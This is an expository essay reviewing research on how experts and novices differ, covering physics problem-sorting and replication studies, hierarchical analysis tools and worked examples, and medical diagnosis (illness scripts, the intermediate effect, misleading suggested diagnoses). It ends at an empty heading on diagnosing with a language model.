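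Even some professors assigned a problem to the wrong principle, though those whom Mason and Singh asked to reconsider or outline a solution were able to correct themselves. Mason and Singh compare this with an earlier study by Frederick Reif and Sue Allen, in which many physics professors said that a pendulum has no acceleration at the lowest point of its swing. A pendulum moves along an arc, so at that point it is still accelerating towards the pivot. The professors' answer would have been right for a block sliding back and forth on a spring, which has no acceleration at its midpoint. Like the chess players who missed the shorter mate, the professors had recognised a familiar type and applied what they knew about it too quickly. A judge who asks an expert only to name the principle will miss errors that a worked solution would expose.

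### Trying to repeat the original result

Nobody can repeat the first sorting study exactly, because the original instructions are lost and only the seven problems mentioned in the published paper are still identifiable. Mason and Singh included those seven in the set they gave to one algebra-based class. For these problems, 19 percent of the students used "ramp" as a category, while 50 percent of Chi's undergraduates had a pile for inclined planes. Eighteen percent of the class used Newton's second law, 31 percent energy principles and 44 percent linear kinematics (the description of motion in a line). According to Mason and Singh, none of Chi's eight undergraduates had used any of these three.

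The lower figure for ramps is not very informative, because students who sort seven problems have fewer chances to use any given label than students who sort 24. The figures for the three principles should be lower for the same reason, which makes them more surprising. But "none" may overstate the contrast, because Chi and colleagues listed only the labels that at least two people in a group had used. One undergraduate could have used each of the three. If 18 percent of all students would sort by Newton's second law, a sample of eight would contain at most one such student more than half the time. For linear kinematics, at 44 percent, this would happen only about 7 percent of the time. Even that difference may depend on wording, because two of Chi's undergraduates had a pile called "velocity and acceleration", which might count as linear kinematics.

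Chance and labelling could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Mason and Singh add that their students were taking the course at the time, whereas Chi's volunteers might have forgotten some of the material.

Other researchers had more trouble getting this result. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes an attempt by Henry Veldhuis with 94 introductory students and 20 professors. He could draw no conclusion from a set of problems that imitated the original or from a second set of ordinary textbook problems. The professors showed the expected pattern only when he built sets that combined every object with every law, so that each law had, for example, a spring, a ramp and a pulley problem. The students' sorting was more complex than the original finding suggests. Wolf and colleagues also informally surveyed physics education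 researchers and heard that most attempts to repeat the study fail and go unpublished. Such a survey can't establish how many attempts there were, but it is a reason not to judge the finding by published successes alone.

### How much depends on the cards

Wolf and colleagues had 18 professors and 23 students sort 50 problems, and they compared the piles without deciding in advance what a good pile was. For each person, they drew a link between two cards every time that person put them in the same pile. The distance between two people is the number of links one would have to add or remove to turn one person's diagram into the other's:

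d = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Xᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ|

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of piles in which the first person put cards i and j together, and Yᵢⱼ is the same for the second person. The factor of ½ is needed because the sum counts every pair of cards twice.

They then looked for the main ways in which the 41 people differed. The largest difference was in how people made piles, and it had little to do with physics. Some, whom they called stackers, made a few large piles and often put a card in more than one. Others, the spreaders, made many small piles. Both groups included professors and students. Expertise was only the second largest source of variation.

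The way they measured distance may partly explain this. Suppose three people each sort the same six cards. The first puts them all in a single pile, which makes 15 links. The second makes two piles of three by principle, and the third makes two different piles of three by object, which makes six links each. The second and third people disagree about what matters in physics, but they are only 8 links apart, while each is 9 links from the first. Large piles contain so many links that a difference in pile size can outweigh a difference in understanding. The result does show that a researcher who compares piles without allowing for their size could easily miss the effect of expertise.

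The choice of problems may be a more serious difficulty. Wolf and colleagues found that some subsets of their 50 problems separated professors from students sharply, while many others did not separate them at all. In his dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), Wolf examined which subsets worked. A surprisingly small number of problems could be enough if they came from a wide range of chapters, needed different kinds of solution and were easy. He concluded that a researcher who wants the classic result has to "rig" the cards in these three ways.

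Choosing problems to bring out a difference between experts and novices is more defensible than the word "rigging" suggests. If surface and principle always coincide, the sorts can't show which one people are using, and if the problems are too hard, the experts may disagree among themselves. In Shih-Yin Lin and Chandralekha Singh's study of quantum mechanics problems, for example, professors judging the sorts sometimes preferred someone else's categories to their own. A well-chosen set of problems is therefore a reasonable way to detect a difference, but a poor guide to how large the difference is in ordinary work. Wolf's method of choosing problems also needs testing on new people, because there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 problems from 50, and with only 41 sorters some sets will separate the groups by chance.

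Physics educators still regard the result with caution. *Semiotic problem framing* (2025) notes that the distinction between surface features and principles varies with context and that studies do not always reproduce it. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the sorting task "notoriously difficult to replicate", then tries it on a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, using 60 multiple-choice questions from old examinations. The model grouped them by method of solution, under headings such as forces, energy and momentum, rather than as a novice would. This single sort by a language model is not evidence about how people differ, but it suggests that a student can now ask for the name of a likely principle without making any of the inferences that lead a physicist to it.

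## Giving physics students the expert's analysis

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried to get students to make a physicist's inferences themselves. *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* (Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues, 1988) describes their computer program, the Hierarchical Analysis Tool. Students had to work through the questions a physicist would consider, in the order a physicist would consider them, without being given the principle or the answer. They chose a principle first and saw equations only at the end. The researchers thought ordinary teaching leaves students to discover this order on their own.

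### The menus for a block on a track

In one problem, a small block starts from rest at height h on a frictionless track that curves down and then levels off. The student has to find the block's speed on the horizontal part. Each screen showed one question with a few possible answers, and the student's choice determined which question came next. Students did not see the reasons in the last column below.

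| Question | Correct choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which principle applies? | Work and energy (not Newton's second law or kinematics, linear momentum or angular momentum) | The problem links a height to a speed, and the shape of the curve doesn't matter |
| Does the system conserve mechanical energy? | Yes | There is no friction, and the track pushes at right angles to the motion, so it does no work |
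| Which energies change? | Kinetic and potential | The block speeds up as it descends |
| What kind of kinetic energy? | Translational | The block slides and does not roll |
| Is it zero at the start or the end? | At the start | The block starts from rest |
| What kind of potential energy? | Gravitational | There is no spring |
| Is it zero at the start or the end? | At the end | We can measure height from the horizontal part |
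| Is there another body to consider? | No | Only the block moves |

The program then displayed the energy principle with the student's choices filled in: potential energy Mgy at the start, kinetic energy ½Mv² at the end, and no work by friction or similar forces. The student still had to set the two energies equal and solve for the speed.

The program supplied the questions, their order and the equations, but the student made every judgment. Some judgments were easy because the problem gives the answer, for example that the block starts from rest. The first menu was much harder because it required choosing a principle, which students, unlike physicists, do badly. A student who chose Newton's second law there would see different menus and end up with different equations, which would be true but awkward to use on a curved track. The program gave no feedback, so it would not warn the student.

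### What changed after five hours

Mestre and colleagues tested the tool on 42 undergraduates who had earned a B or better in a first physics course for majors or engineers. They used pretest scores to divide the students into three groups of 14. Everyone solved the same 25 problems in five one-hour sessions over about three weeks. One group used the tool, another used their textbook, and the third used an equation finder. The researchers designed the equation finder to suit the way novices usually work. It was a database of 178 textbook equations that students could narrow down by type of problem (such as "inclined plane"), by variable or by physics term.

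Before and after the sessions, the students took two tests. One measured how they classified problems. Each of its 20 items showed a model problem and two others, and the student chose the one that "would be solved most similarly" to the model. Only one of the two shared the model's principle, and the researchers varied which of them looked like the model. A student who judged only by appearance would get about half the items right, as would one who guessed. The other test had seven problems like those on a final exam.

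| Percent correct | Classifying, before | Classifying, after | Solving, before | Solving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Analysis Tool | 56 | 66 | 29 | 41 |
| Equation finder | 61 | 61 | 36 | 45 |
| Textbook | 62 | 58 | 32 | 44 |

Only the tool group got better at classifying problems. Its largest gain, 17 percentage points, came on the hardest items, where the wrong problem looked like the model problem and the right one didn't. These gains are statistically significant but small. A ten-point gain on the 20-item test is two more correct answers, and a 17-point gain on the five hardest items is less than one more.

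The tool group also started lowest. A group that scores badly on one test partly through bad luck will tend to score closer to the average on the next, an effect known as regression to the mean. The three groups averaged 60 percent before training, so if the tool group's low start was entirely luck, it would have risen to about 60 without any teaching. In that case the final scores are the better comparison, and they put the tool group 5 points ahead of the equation-finder group and 8 ahead of the textbook group. Comparing gains instead puts it 10 and 14 points ahead. The true effect probably lies between the two sets of figures.

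The students took the classifying test without the tool, so their improvement counts as acquiring rather than borrowing. However, the test used the same 20 items both times, so the cases were not entirely new. Memory of the items is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because the other two groups also saw them twice and did not improve.

It is less clear what the students learned. "Solved most similarly" is vague, and a student could reasonably take it to mean "with similar formulas". After 25 problems that each began with choosing a principle, a student will have a much better idea of what a physicist means by the phrase. Some of the gain may have come from understanding the question better rather than from a new skill in recognising principles. This would fit Hardiman and colleagues' finding that novices can use deep structure under some conditions.

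The tool gave students no advantage in solving problems. All three groups improved by 9 to 13 points, mainly on problems that needed only one principle, and the tool group still had the lowest score at the end. Keystroke records help explain why, since they show that students using the tool carried out an appropriate analysis on fewer than half of the 25 training problems. Mestre and colleagues blame the short training and the lack of feedback, which left students unable to tell whether they were using the tool properly.

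This trial is weak evidence against the expert's method, because the students often didn't manage to follow it. *A Synthesis of Discipline-Based Education Research in Physics* describes a more successful attempt by Joan Heller and Frederick Reif, who gave students procedures for describing a problem in terms of motion and forces. On three test problems, these students produced better descriptions, force diagrams, equations and answers than students who worked unguided. In other studies in the same review, however, students who drew an incorrect force diagram did worse than students who drew none. This may be because weaker students draw more incorrect diagrams, but an expert's format may also do harm when a novice fills it in wrongly.

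The Massachusetts group later reported better results from three experiments with this kind of analysis, described in *Constraining novices to perform expert-like problem analyses* (Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues, 1992). Students again made more expert-like judgments about which problems have similar solutions, and the researchers attributed the change to greater attention to deep structure. They also concluded that the analyses can improve problem solving, which the 1988 trial had not shown. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect on classifying problems than for the effect on solving them.

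William Gerace, a physicist in the group, described a larger study at a workshop that year. Students in a large mechanics course had to write a qualitative analysis before solving a problem, and received marks for it in homework and examinations (Gerace, 1992, in *Contributions from Cognitive Research to Mathematics and Science Education*). In 1996 Leonard, Dufresne and Mestre reported on a course in which students wrote down the principle, why it applied and how they would use it. They found that this helped students identify principles and that they could still recall the main ones months after the course ended. This later recall is better evidence of lasting change than a test at the end of five sessions, but these students had practised for a whole course.

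### Feedback that explains the principle

Mestre later helped study the feedback that the tool had lacked. In *Impact of a short intervention on novices' categorization criteria*, Docktor, Mestre and Ross (2012) showed pairs of problems on a computer to students finishing an algebra-based mechanics course. The students judged whether the two problems would be solved similarly and explained why. Some then learned only whether they were right, while others read an explanation that linked each problem's features to the concepts and principles needed to solve it.

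The explanations led students to cite principles more often in their reasons, while those who hadn't read them mostly cited quantities given in the problem. But the students still did poorly on the judgments themselves.

Students can evidently learn to talk about principles before they can tell which one applies. For example, a student who has read several explanations might write that both problems about the man on the rope need conservation of energy. This sounds like a physicist's reason, but it is wrong for the problem that asks for the tension. A teacher who checked only whether the student cited a principle would overestimate what the student had learned.

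The students seem to have learned something, since they had to judge each pair before they saw the feedback on it. It was closer to a habit of looking for a principle than to the ability to find the right one.

Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2002), in *Situational Knowledge in Physics*, offer a possible reason. Novices have trouble identifying deep features, so they find it hard to follow an expert who explains how to use them. Savelsbergh and colleagues add that learning to analyse problems in general doesn't seem to help much. Students need to know how particular features matter in a particular subject. In contrast, about a minute of instruction helps laypeople sex day-old chicks, because they can see the cue they are told to look for.

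### Cards with the solution printed on them

Harper, Hite and colleagues, in *Student Categorization of Problems*, repeated the card-sorting task with 18 problems but printed a worked solution on every card. They had a different purpose, which was to see whether students would group problems by how much information each contained or how many answers it had. The first ten participants were honours engineering students at Ohio State University who had completed courses in mechanics and in electricity and magnetism.

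Nine of the ten sorted the cards by principle, and the other sorted them by difficulty. This surprised the researchers because these students had spent about as long on physics as the undergraduates in Chi's original study, who had sorted mostly by objects.

Each solution began with an instruction such as "Apply conservation of energy", so the students might have just copied the label. Harper and colleagues removed that line and interviewed a comparable group of students, who also all sorted by principle. But the rest of the solution remained, and it made the deep structure a surface feature. If a card sets kinetic plus potential energy at one point equal to the same sum at another, anyone who knows the symbols can see that it uses conservation of energy.

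The solutions may not be the whole explanation. The students were honours students whose physics courses used interactive lectures and group problem solving, and the problems had more elaborate settings than Chi's. Harper and colleagues mention all of these possibilities. No group sorted the same cards without the solutions, which would have been the most direct way to decide between these explanations.

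If the solutions did make the difference, the students borrowed this expertise. They could sort by principle because someone else had chosen the principle and applied it. Recognising which principle a solution uses is useful to someone who has to judge finished work, but it is easier than deciding whether that principle is the right one. The cards did not test this harder judgment, because their solutions were meant to be correct.

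One of the cards shows how much a solution can do for its reader. A cannonball slides up the tilted, frictionless deck of a pirate ship at 5 metres per second, and the problem asks for its speed after 3 metres. The ball starts with 12.5 joules of kinetic energy but would need 14.7 joules to get that far. The card's writer therefore calculates a kinetic energy of minus 2.2 joules and points out that this is impossible. A reader who might have reported a speed now knows that the ball never gets there, although the writer, not the reader, noticed the problem.

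*A Synthesis of Discipline-Based Education Research in Physics* describes a study in which only a third to a half of students recognised when they had used an inappropriate principle in their own work. They explained their mistakes better with both a correct solution and a rubric for diagnosing errors than with only the instructor's solution, or only their textbook and notes. A novice checking a solution may therefore need to know what kinds of mistakes to look for, as well as what a good solution looks like.

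### Working memory and worked examples

Gerace argues that students who work backward from the unknown have little capacity left to notice what the problem has in common with others. They can then get the answer without learning how to solve other problems of the same type.

The psychologist John Sweller developed this idea into cognitive load theory, which holds that instruction should avoid using up the limited working memory that students need for learning. One prediction is that beginners may learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems. Ward and Sweller tested this in classes on optics and the description of motion. They found that worked examples were more effective if they met certain conditions, such as directing students' attention to the important features without overloading them.

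The theory may also explain part of the trouble with the Hierarchical Analysis Tool. Students didn't have to decide what to ask next, but they still had to answer eight questions about the track problem and did not see an example of a correct analysis. With a correct analysis to study, they could have concentrated on why each choice was right.

A good example is not enough if students only copy it. In a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues, students studied worked examples and then solved 19 problems, 12 of them similar to the examples. The more successful students averaged 82 percent and the less successful 46 percent. The successful students looked back at particular lines of an example to check a step, while the less successful reread it from the beginning, looking for a procedure to copy. The researchers defined the two groups by their scores, so the difference in method might be a result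 of understanding the physics rather than a cause of it.

Smith, Mestre and Ross tracked the eye movements of students studying worked solutions. The students spent a large share of their time on the sentences that explained the concepts, and often looked back and forth between these and the equations. Yet they later remembered little of what the sentences said. So a student can use an explanation to make sense of one solution and remember hardly any of it when working on the next problem.

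### Comparing two problems with one principle

In experiments published in the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied why people fail to use a solution they have already seen. They used an old puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The doctor can aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, but only about one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

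Gick and Holyoak had some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress but cannot send his whole army down any one road, because the roads are mined. He divides the army into small groups that arrive from all sides at once. About three in ten readers then solved the tumour problem without a hint. When told that the story might help, about three quarters solved it. Most people could use the idea, then, but did not see that it applied without the hint. An expert would see this by recognising the type of problem.

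Adding a statement of the general principle to a single story did not help people make the connection unprompted. They did better when they read two stories that had the same principle but different settings and described what the stories had in common. The better they described the shared principle, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. Adding the statement of the principle also helped when people read two stories.

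This may be why students so often fail to apply a physics explanation beyond the problem it came with. With only one example, a student can't tell which parts of the explanation belong to the principle and which to the block, the spring or the rope. If the student compares a block falling onto a spring with a roller coaster, the objects differ but the energy argument stays the same. The student could also compare the two slope questions, about speed and acceleration, which involve the same objects but need different arguments.

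Mason and Singh (2016), in *Using Categorization of Problems as an Instructional Tool to Help Introductory Students*, suggest having students do the sorting task in small groups for this purpose. They base the suggestion on how students and physicists sort problems, not on a trial of the teaching method. Docktor and colleagues had students compare many pairs of problems, with explanations, and the students still judged poorly. A short session of comparing problems may not be enough, because a mechanics student has to learn several principles and the conditions that separate them, whereas a few stories about armies and rays share one simple idea.

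### When guidance gets in the way

Help that suits a beginner can slow down someone who knows more. A physicist who saw at once that the track problem needs conservation of energy would gain nothing from eight menus, and would have to match each question to a solution she already had. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. In one study they trained apprentices in mechanical trades, who at first learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As the apprentices gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and eventually they learned more from solving problems.

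Cognitive load theory explains both this and the benefit to beginners through the effect on working memory. Beginners have no schema for the problem, so an explanation spares them work that would otherwise fill working memory. Someone who has the schema must process the explanation as well as their own solution and check that the two agree, which adds to the load.

A student may therefore need full worked examples at the start of a course and be better off without them by the end. A trial that gives the same help to everyone in a mixed-ability class could show no average effect even if the help benefits the weaker students and holds back the stronger ones.

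## Doctors and students diagnosing patients

In the early 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues at Michigan State University, and another group at McMaster University in Canada, looked for a method that makes some doctors good at diagnosis and that medical schools could teach. They watched students and experienced doctors interview people trained to play patients. The students and doctors thought aloud during the interview or explained their thinking afterwards while watching a video of themselves.

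Doctors and students used much the same method. Within a few minutes they thought of several possible diagnoses, then looked for information that would confirm or rule out each one. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that experts didn't have more hypotheses than novices, or have them sooner, but that their hypotheses were better. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. De Groot's chess masters similarly considered better moves than weaker players did, but not more of them.

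Doctors who solved one case did not reliably solve the next. Scores on different cases typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, so success on one case explained 1 to 9 percent of the variation in success on another. Elstein called this content specificity, and Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, note that it occurs even with cases from a single specialty. But one case is a rough test of ability, so the correlations would be fairly low even if a general skill mattered.

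Thirty years later, Elstein still thought that diagnostic accuracy depends more on knowledge of the subject than on strategy. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) point out that successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both test hypotheses. Telling students to test hypotheses is therefore telling them to do what they already do. The later dispute was about what experienced doctors know and how they use it.

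### Reasoning from findings to diagnosis

Vimla Patel and Guy Groen thought the direction of reasoning made the difference. They gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart, and asked them to diagnose it and explain what was happening in the body. Those who got it right reasoned forward, from the findings to the diagnosis. For example, needle marks suggest injected drugs, and injecting drugs can let bacteria into the blood. Those who got it wrong also reasoned backward, starting from a hypothesis and using it to explain the findings.

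As in physics, people may reason forward simply because they recognise the problem. Patel, Arocha and Groen tested cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons on cases inside and outside their own fields. The specialists reasoned forward about the parts they knew. They ignored the unfamiliar parts or reasoned backward to explain them.

An experiment suggests that beginners can do worse when they imitate experts' forward reasoning, which seems to require collecting the facts first. Norman, Lee Brooks and colleagues taught psychology undergraduates to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They told some students to think of a diagnosis before searching for features, and others to list the features first. LeBlanc (2000), in *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, reports that the students who began with a diagnosis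 found more of the right features and made more accurate diagnoses. Novices who start with the features don't yet know which ones matter, and the students who did so also listed irrelevant features, which they then had to explain.

### Condensed knowledge and illness scripts

Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen proposed that medical knowledge changes form as doctors gain experience. Schmidt and Rikers (2007), in *How expertise develops in medicine*, illustrate this with a feverish young man who has shaking chills, low blood pressure and needle marks on his arm. A sixth-year student explains that contaminated needles put bacteria into his blood, that his immune response caused the fever, and that bacterial toxins widened his arteries, which lowered his blood pressure. A specialist in internal medicine says only that he has developed sepsis from contaminated needles.

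The word "sepsis" covers the student's whole chain of causes. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulation, in which many detailed ideas are condensed into a few clinical concepts that explain just as much. Norman compares it to knowing the answer to 14 × 14 without having to multiply. Doctors can still explain the details. When Margje van de Wiel and colleagues asked doctors and students to explain 20 clinical terms, the doctors generally gave fuller and better accounts of the underlying biology. A student who has only borrowed the word "sepsis" would have more trouble than a doctor when a patient doesn't fit the usual picture.

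As doctors see more patients, they reorganise this knowledge into illness scripts. The main addition is enabling conditions, Schmidt and Rikers' term for facts about a person's life that make a disease more or less likely. During a flu epidemic, a doctor will probably think of influenza when a patient has a fever. Malaria also becomes a serious possibility if the patient has just returned from a region where it occurs.

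In the key experiment, Peter Hobus gave family doctors 16 short cases, each consisting of one complaint and several enabling conditions. Experienced doctors were almost twice as good at diagnosing them as inexperienced ones. In a second experiment he left out the enabling conditions, and the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that experienced doctors get much more out of a patient's background. Schmidt and Rikers go too far when they conclude that advanced expertise seems to depend solely on knowledge of enabling conditions, because a case reduced to one complaint gives an expert almost no chance to use any other skill.

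A novice can borrow one enabling condition in seconds, for example by being told to ask feverish patients about travel, but learning the conditions for hundreds of diseases takes much longer. Doctors who have seen more patients with a disease can name more of its enabling conditions, and Schmidt and Rikers think people learn them better from practice than from lectures.

Explanations can still help novices acquire part of a script. Nicole Woods and colleagues taught students several diseases, either as lists of features or with the biological causes of those features. Both groups diagnosed equally well at first, but a week later those who had learned the causes did better. Knowing the causes probably helped them reconstruct features they had forgotten. The benefit lasted longer than in the physics study, where students used explanations while reading but then remembered little of them, although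 a week is a short time in medical training.

### What doctors remember about a case

Because chess masters recall positions so well, researchers expected experienced doctors to recall more about a patient than students do. Schmidt and Boshuizen asked people at different levels of expertise to read a case and write down what they remembered. Advanced students recalled more than both beginners and experts, which psychologists call the intermediate effect.

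One possible explanation is that experts have condensed their knowledge. Beginners don't understand enough of the case to remember it well. Advanced students work through each symptom and connect it to the biology, so they remember a lot of detail. Experts recognise the pattern and remember the few findings that matter for the diagnosis. A doctor who has diagnosed an ear infection, for example, gains little by remembering the patient's normal pulse. In chess, by contrast, moving one pawn to a neighbouring square can change the best move, so a master has reason to remember every piece.

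Critics suspected that doctors remembered more than they bothered to write down. Kevin Eva and colleagues therefore tested recognition, in which people only have to say whether they have seen an item before, and intermediates still did better. Anique de Bruin and colleagues led half of their experts to believe that national authorities would judge what they wrote, but this did not change how much they recalled.

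Norman and colleagues found an apparent exception to the intermediate effect when they gave kidney specialists and advanced students cases made up entirely of laboratory results. The specialists recalled far more than the students. It later emerged that the researchers had asked everyone to comment on each result as they read. Paul Wimmers and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without this request, and the specialists recalled more than the students only when asked to comment. Otherwise, the intermediate effect returned. Experts can evidently remember the details if they have to attend to them, but they don't normally do so. Schmidt and Rikers mention one other study in which experts recalled more, and nobody has explained that result.

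The effect shows that medical reasoning can look thorough without being expert. An advanced student's account may contain more facts and more biology than a specialist's, and a layperson could easily mistake it for the expert's.

### Restating a complaint

To see what a doctor does with the details of an everyday case, suppose a 46-year-old woman says that her right hand has tingled at night for three months. The tingling wakes her, and shaking the hand helps. It affects her thumb, index and middle fingers but not her little finger. She works at a computer, takes tablets for an underactive thyroid, and sometimes has a stiff neck, though moving her neck doesn't bring on the tingling.

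A student might write all of this down in the order she said it. A clinician would restate much of it:

| The student's list | The clinician's version | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, mostly at night | Gradual and intermittent | A stroke is unlikely, since it usually begins suddenly |
| Right hand only | One-sided | General nerve damage is less likely, since it usually affects both sides |
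| Thumb, index and middle fingers | Area of the median nerve | The trouble may be at the wrist, where this nerve runs through a narrow tunnel |
| Little finger normal | Ulnar nerve spared | A nerve trapped at the elbow is less likely |
| Stiff neck at times | Tingling unrelated to neck movement | A nerve trapped in the neck is less likely |
| Thyroid tablets | Enabling condition | An underactive thyroid makes pressure on the median nerve more likely |

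The doctor can then summarise the case in one sentence: a middle-aged woman with an underactive thyroid has gradual, intermittent, night-time tingling in the part of one hand served by the median nerve. This points to carpal tunnel syndrome, in which the nerve is squeezed at the wrist. The doctor would still examine the hand, but with a short list of things to check.

"Area of the median nerve" is an inferred cue. The patient says which fingers are affected, and the doctor needs to know anatomy to see what they have in common. The normal little finger matters because it rules things out, as the absence of an outside force does in a mechanics problem. A student could easily leave it off the list because nothing is wrong with it.

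Georges Bordage calls words such as "gradual" and "one-sided" semantic qualifiers. Most belong to pairs of opposites (gradual or sudden, one-sided or two-sided), so each word separates one group of diseases from another. LeBlanc describes a study by Rowland Chang, Bordage and Karen Connell in which clinicians who made the correct diagnosis used three times as many of these qualifiers as those who did not. In *Problem formulation by medical students* (2007), Auclair asked 32 third-year students to summarise and diagnose a complex case of endocarditis. Twelve diagnosed it correctly, and almost all the others had listed facts without relating them to one another.

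People who summarise a case well may already know more about it. Someone who suspects carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, will find the sentence above easier to write. Norman warns that people who solve a problem probably know more about it in every respect, so almost any kind of knowledge will seem to be associated with success. But when Auclair gave a later group of 25 students the problem already formulated, 19 diagnosed it correctly. This suggests that novices can borrow a good summary, although whoever wrote it had already picked out the facts that mattered.

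Brooks, Vicki LeBlanc and Norman also gave people a restatement, this time of signs visible in a photograph. Medical students and experienced internists went through 15 cases three times. At first they had only a short history, then also a photograph of the patient's head and shoulders, and finally a description of the visible signs in medical terms, such as "ptosis" for a drooping eyelid. Both groups became more accurate each time. Some of the last improvement may have come from seeing the case a third time. Still, even the experts seem to have missed some visible signs, or not seen their importance until someone named them.

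### Remembered patients

Brooks and Norman argued that doctors also diagnose by similarity. When a new patient resembles one they have seen before, the earlier diagnosis comes to mind, often without their knowing why.

With Scott Allen, they tested this on medical students who had not studied skin diseases. The students learned the rules for diagnosing six diseases, practised on 24 photographs, and then diagnosed new ones. The researchers varied the practice photographs so that some of the new ones resembled one the student had already seen. LeBlanc reports that students were right 89 percent of the time when the similar practice photograph showed the same disease, and 42 percent when it showed a different one. All the students had learned the same rules, so a single remembered photograph could strongly affect how they applied them.

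The gap of 47 percentage points does not measure how much similarity helps doctors in the clinic. The researchers chose some of the practice photographs to mislead, whereas in the clinic, skin conditions that look alike are more often the same disease. One picture out of 24 also probably affects a diagnosis more than one patient out of the thousands a doctor has seen.

Similarity to particular cases can't be the whole explanation either. In an experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, people learned to classify distorted versions of a pattern. They later classified the undistorted original, which they had never seen, more accurately than other new versions. They must have learned something like an average of the versions they had seen. A doctor who relied only on remembered patients would also misdiagnose the first case they saw of every disease.

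Schmidt and Mamede think doctors probably have several of these kinds of knowledge and use whichever they need. Elstein and Schwarz suggest that doctors diagnose easy cases by recognising them and hard ones by testing hypotheses. Whether a case is easy depends on the doctor, so a specialist might recognise at a glance a case that a student has to reason through carefully.

Teachers can't pass on a memory of thousands of patients by explaining it, but they can choose which examples students see. Rose Hatala and colleagues had students practise reading ECGs either one diagnosis at a time or with different diagnoses mixed. The students who practised with mixed diagnoses did better on new ECGs, perhaps because they had to learn what separates one diagnosis from another.

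### When someone suggests a diagnosis

A novice with an adviser often hears the diagnosis before examining the evidence. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman found that a correct suggestion helps people notice clinical signs. Students who had the right diagnosis in mind reported 20 percent more of the signs visible in a photograph than students who tried to avoid thinking of any diagnosis. Students considering five possibilities, one of them correct, came in between.

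Students with the right diagnosis were no more likely than the others to report signs that weren't in the picture, so they weren't simply listing everything that goes with the disease. When the researchers asked about particular signs directly, students without the diagnosis recognised them about as well. The suggestion seems mainly to have guided where people looked.

LeBlanc then tested wrong suggestions as well. She showed eight photographs to 20 medical students about to begin their hospital training and to 20 family medicine residents, qualified doctors with 6 to 18 months of specialist training. Each photograph showed a classic case of one disease and came with a short history and a tentative diagnosis. Both fit either the correct disease or a plausible alternative.

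| | Students, right suggestion | Students, wrong suggestion | Residents, right suggestion | Residents, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct diagnosis | 80% | 7% | 81% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong alternative | 3% | 67% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported signs of the correct disease | 49% | 35% | 53% | 40% |
| Reported signs of the alternative | 6% | 27% | 8% | 24% |

When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, people missed signs that were present and reported signs that experts agreed were absent. A man with stomach cancer had tanned skin, which students more often called jaundice if they had liver cancer in mind, even though the whites of his eyes were not yellow. A boy had swollen glands from mumps, and students were more likely to describe him as moon-faced when the suggestion was Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder that rounds the face.

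Four signs of the correct diseases were easy to misread in this way. Residents named these signs correctly 85 percent of the time after a right suggestion. After a wrong one, they named them correctly 50 percent of the time and misread them as signs of the alternative 45 percent of the time. The residents had completed the hospital training that the students were about to begin and had then worked as doctors for 6 to 18 months, but this experience did not obviously protect them from being misled.

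The procedure probably made the effect larger, because LeBlanc first asked people to look for the features that would have led to the suggested diagnosis. She asked for everything important, including signs against it, only afterwards. Nobody saw the photographs without a suggestion, so we can't tell from the table how much the right suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones harmed.

Hatala, Norman and Brooks had included that comparison in an earlier experiment with ECGs. Compared with having no history, a history that pointed to the correct diagnosis made students, residents and cardiologists alike more accurate, and one that pointed to an alternative made them less accurate.

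### Trying to undo a wrong suggestion

A less convincing suggestion might be safer for a novice. LeBlanc tried this by pairing a wrong diagnosis with a history that fitted the right one. Students then accepted the wrong diagnosis in 29 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent when the history supported it. The change in history had less effect on the signs they reported. They still reported 25 percent of the signs of the wrong diagnosis, compared with 28 percent when the history supported it.

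A second opinion also had only a limited effect. When students heard the wrong diagnosis first and the correct one afterwards, they chose the correct one in 35 percent of cases and stayed with the wrong one in 60 percent. In the first experiment, where they heard only the wrong diagnosis, they chose the correct one in 7 percent of cases. When they heard the correct diagnosis first, they kept to it 78 percent of the time.

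LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues tested whether reminding students of the alternatives would reduce the effect of a suggested diagnosis. The students read ECGs with a suggested diagnosis, after hearing either that one of three named diagnoses was correct or that any of the ten they had learned was possible. Naming only three diagnoses did not reduce the effect of the suggestion on the features students reported. In LeBlanc's thesis, which includes an experiment of the same design, a wrong suggestion lowered correct diagnoses from 86 to 49 percent with three options and from 81 to 46 percent with ten.

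Tavinder Ark, Brooks and Eva had more success with advice about how to reason. They taught undergraduates with no medical training to read ECGs, and told some of them to use a trace's resemblance to ones they had seen and also to check its features carefully. These students diagnosed new traces more accurately than students who weren't given this advice. The advice takes a minute to give, but the students needed training first. Someone who has never seen an ECG has no earlier traces to compare a new one with and doesn't know which features to check.

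### Diagnosing with a language model

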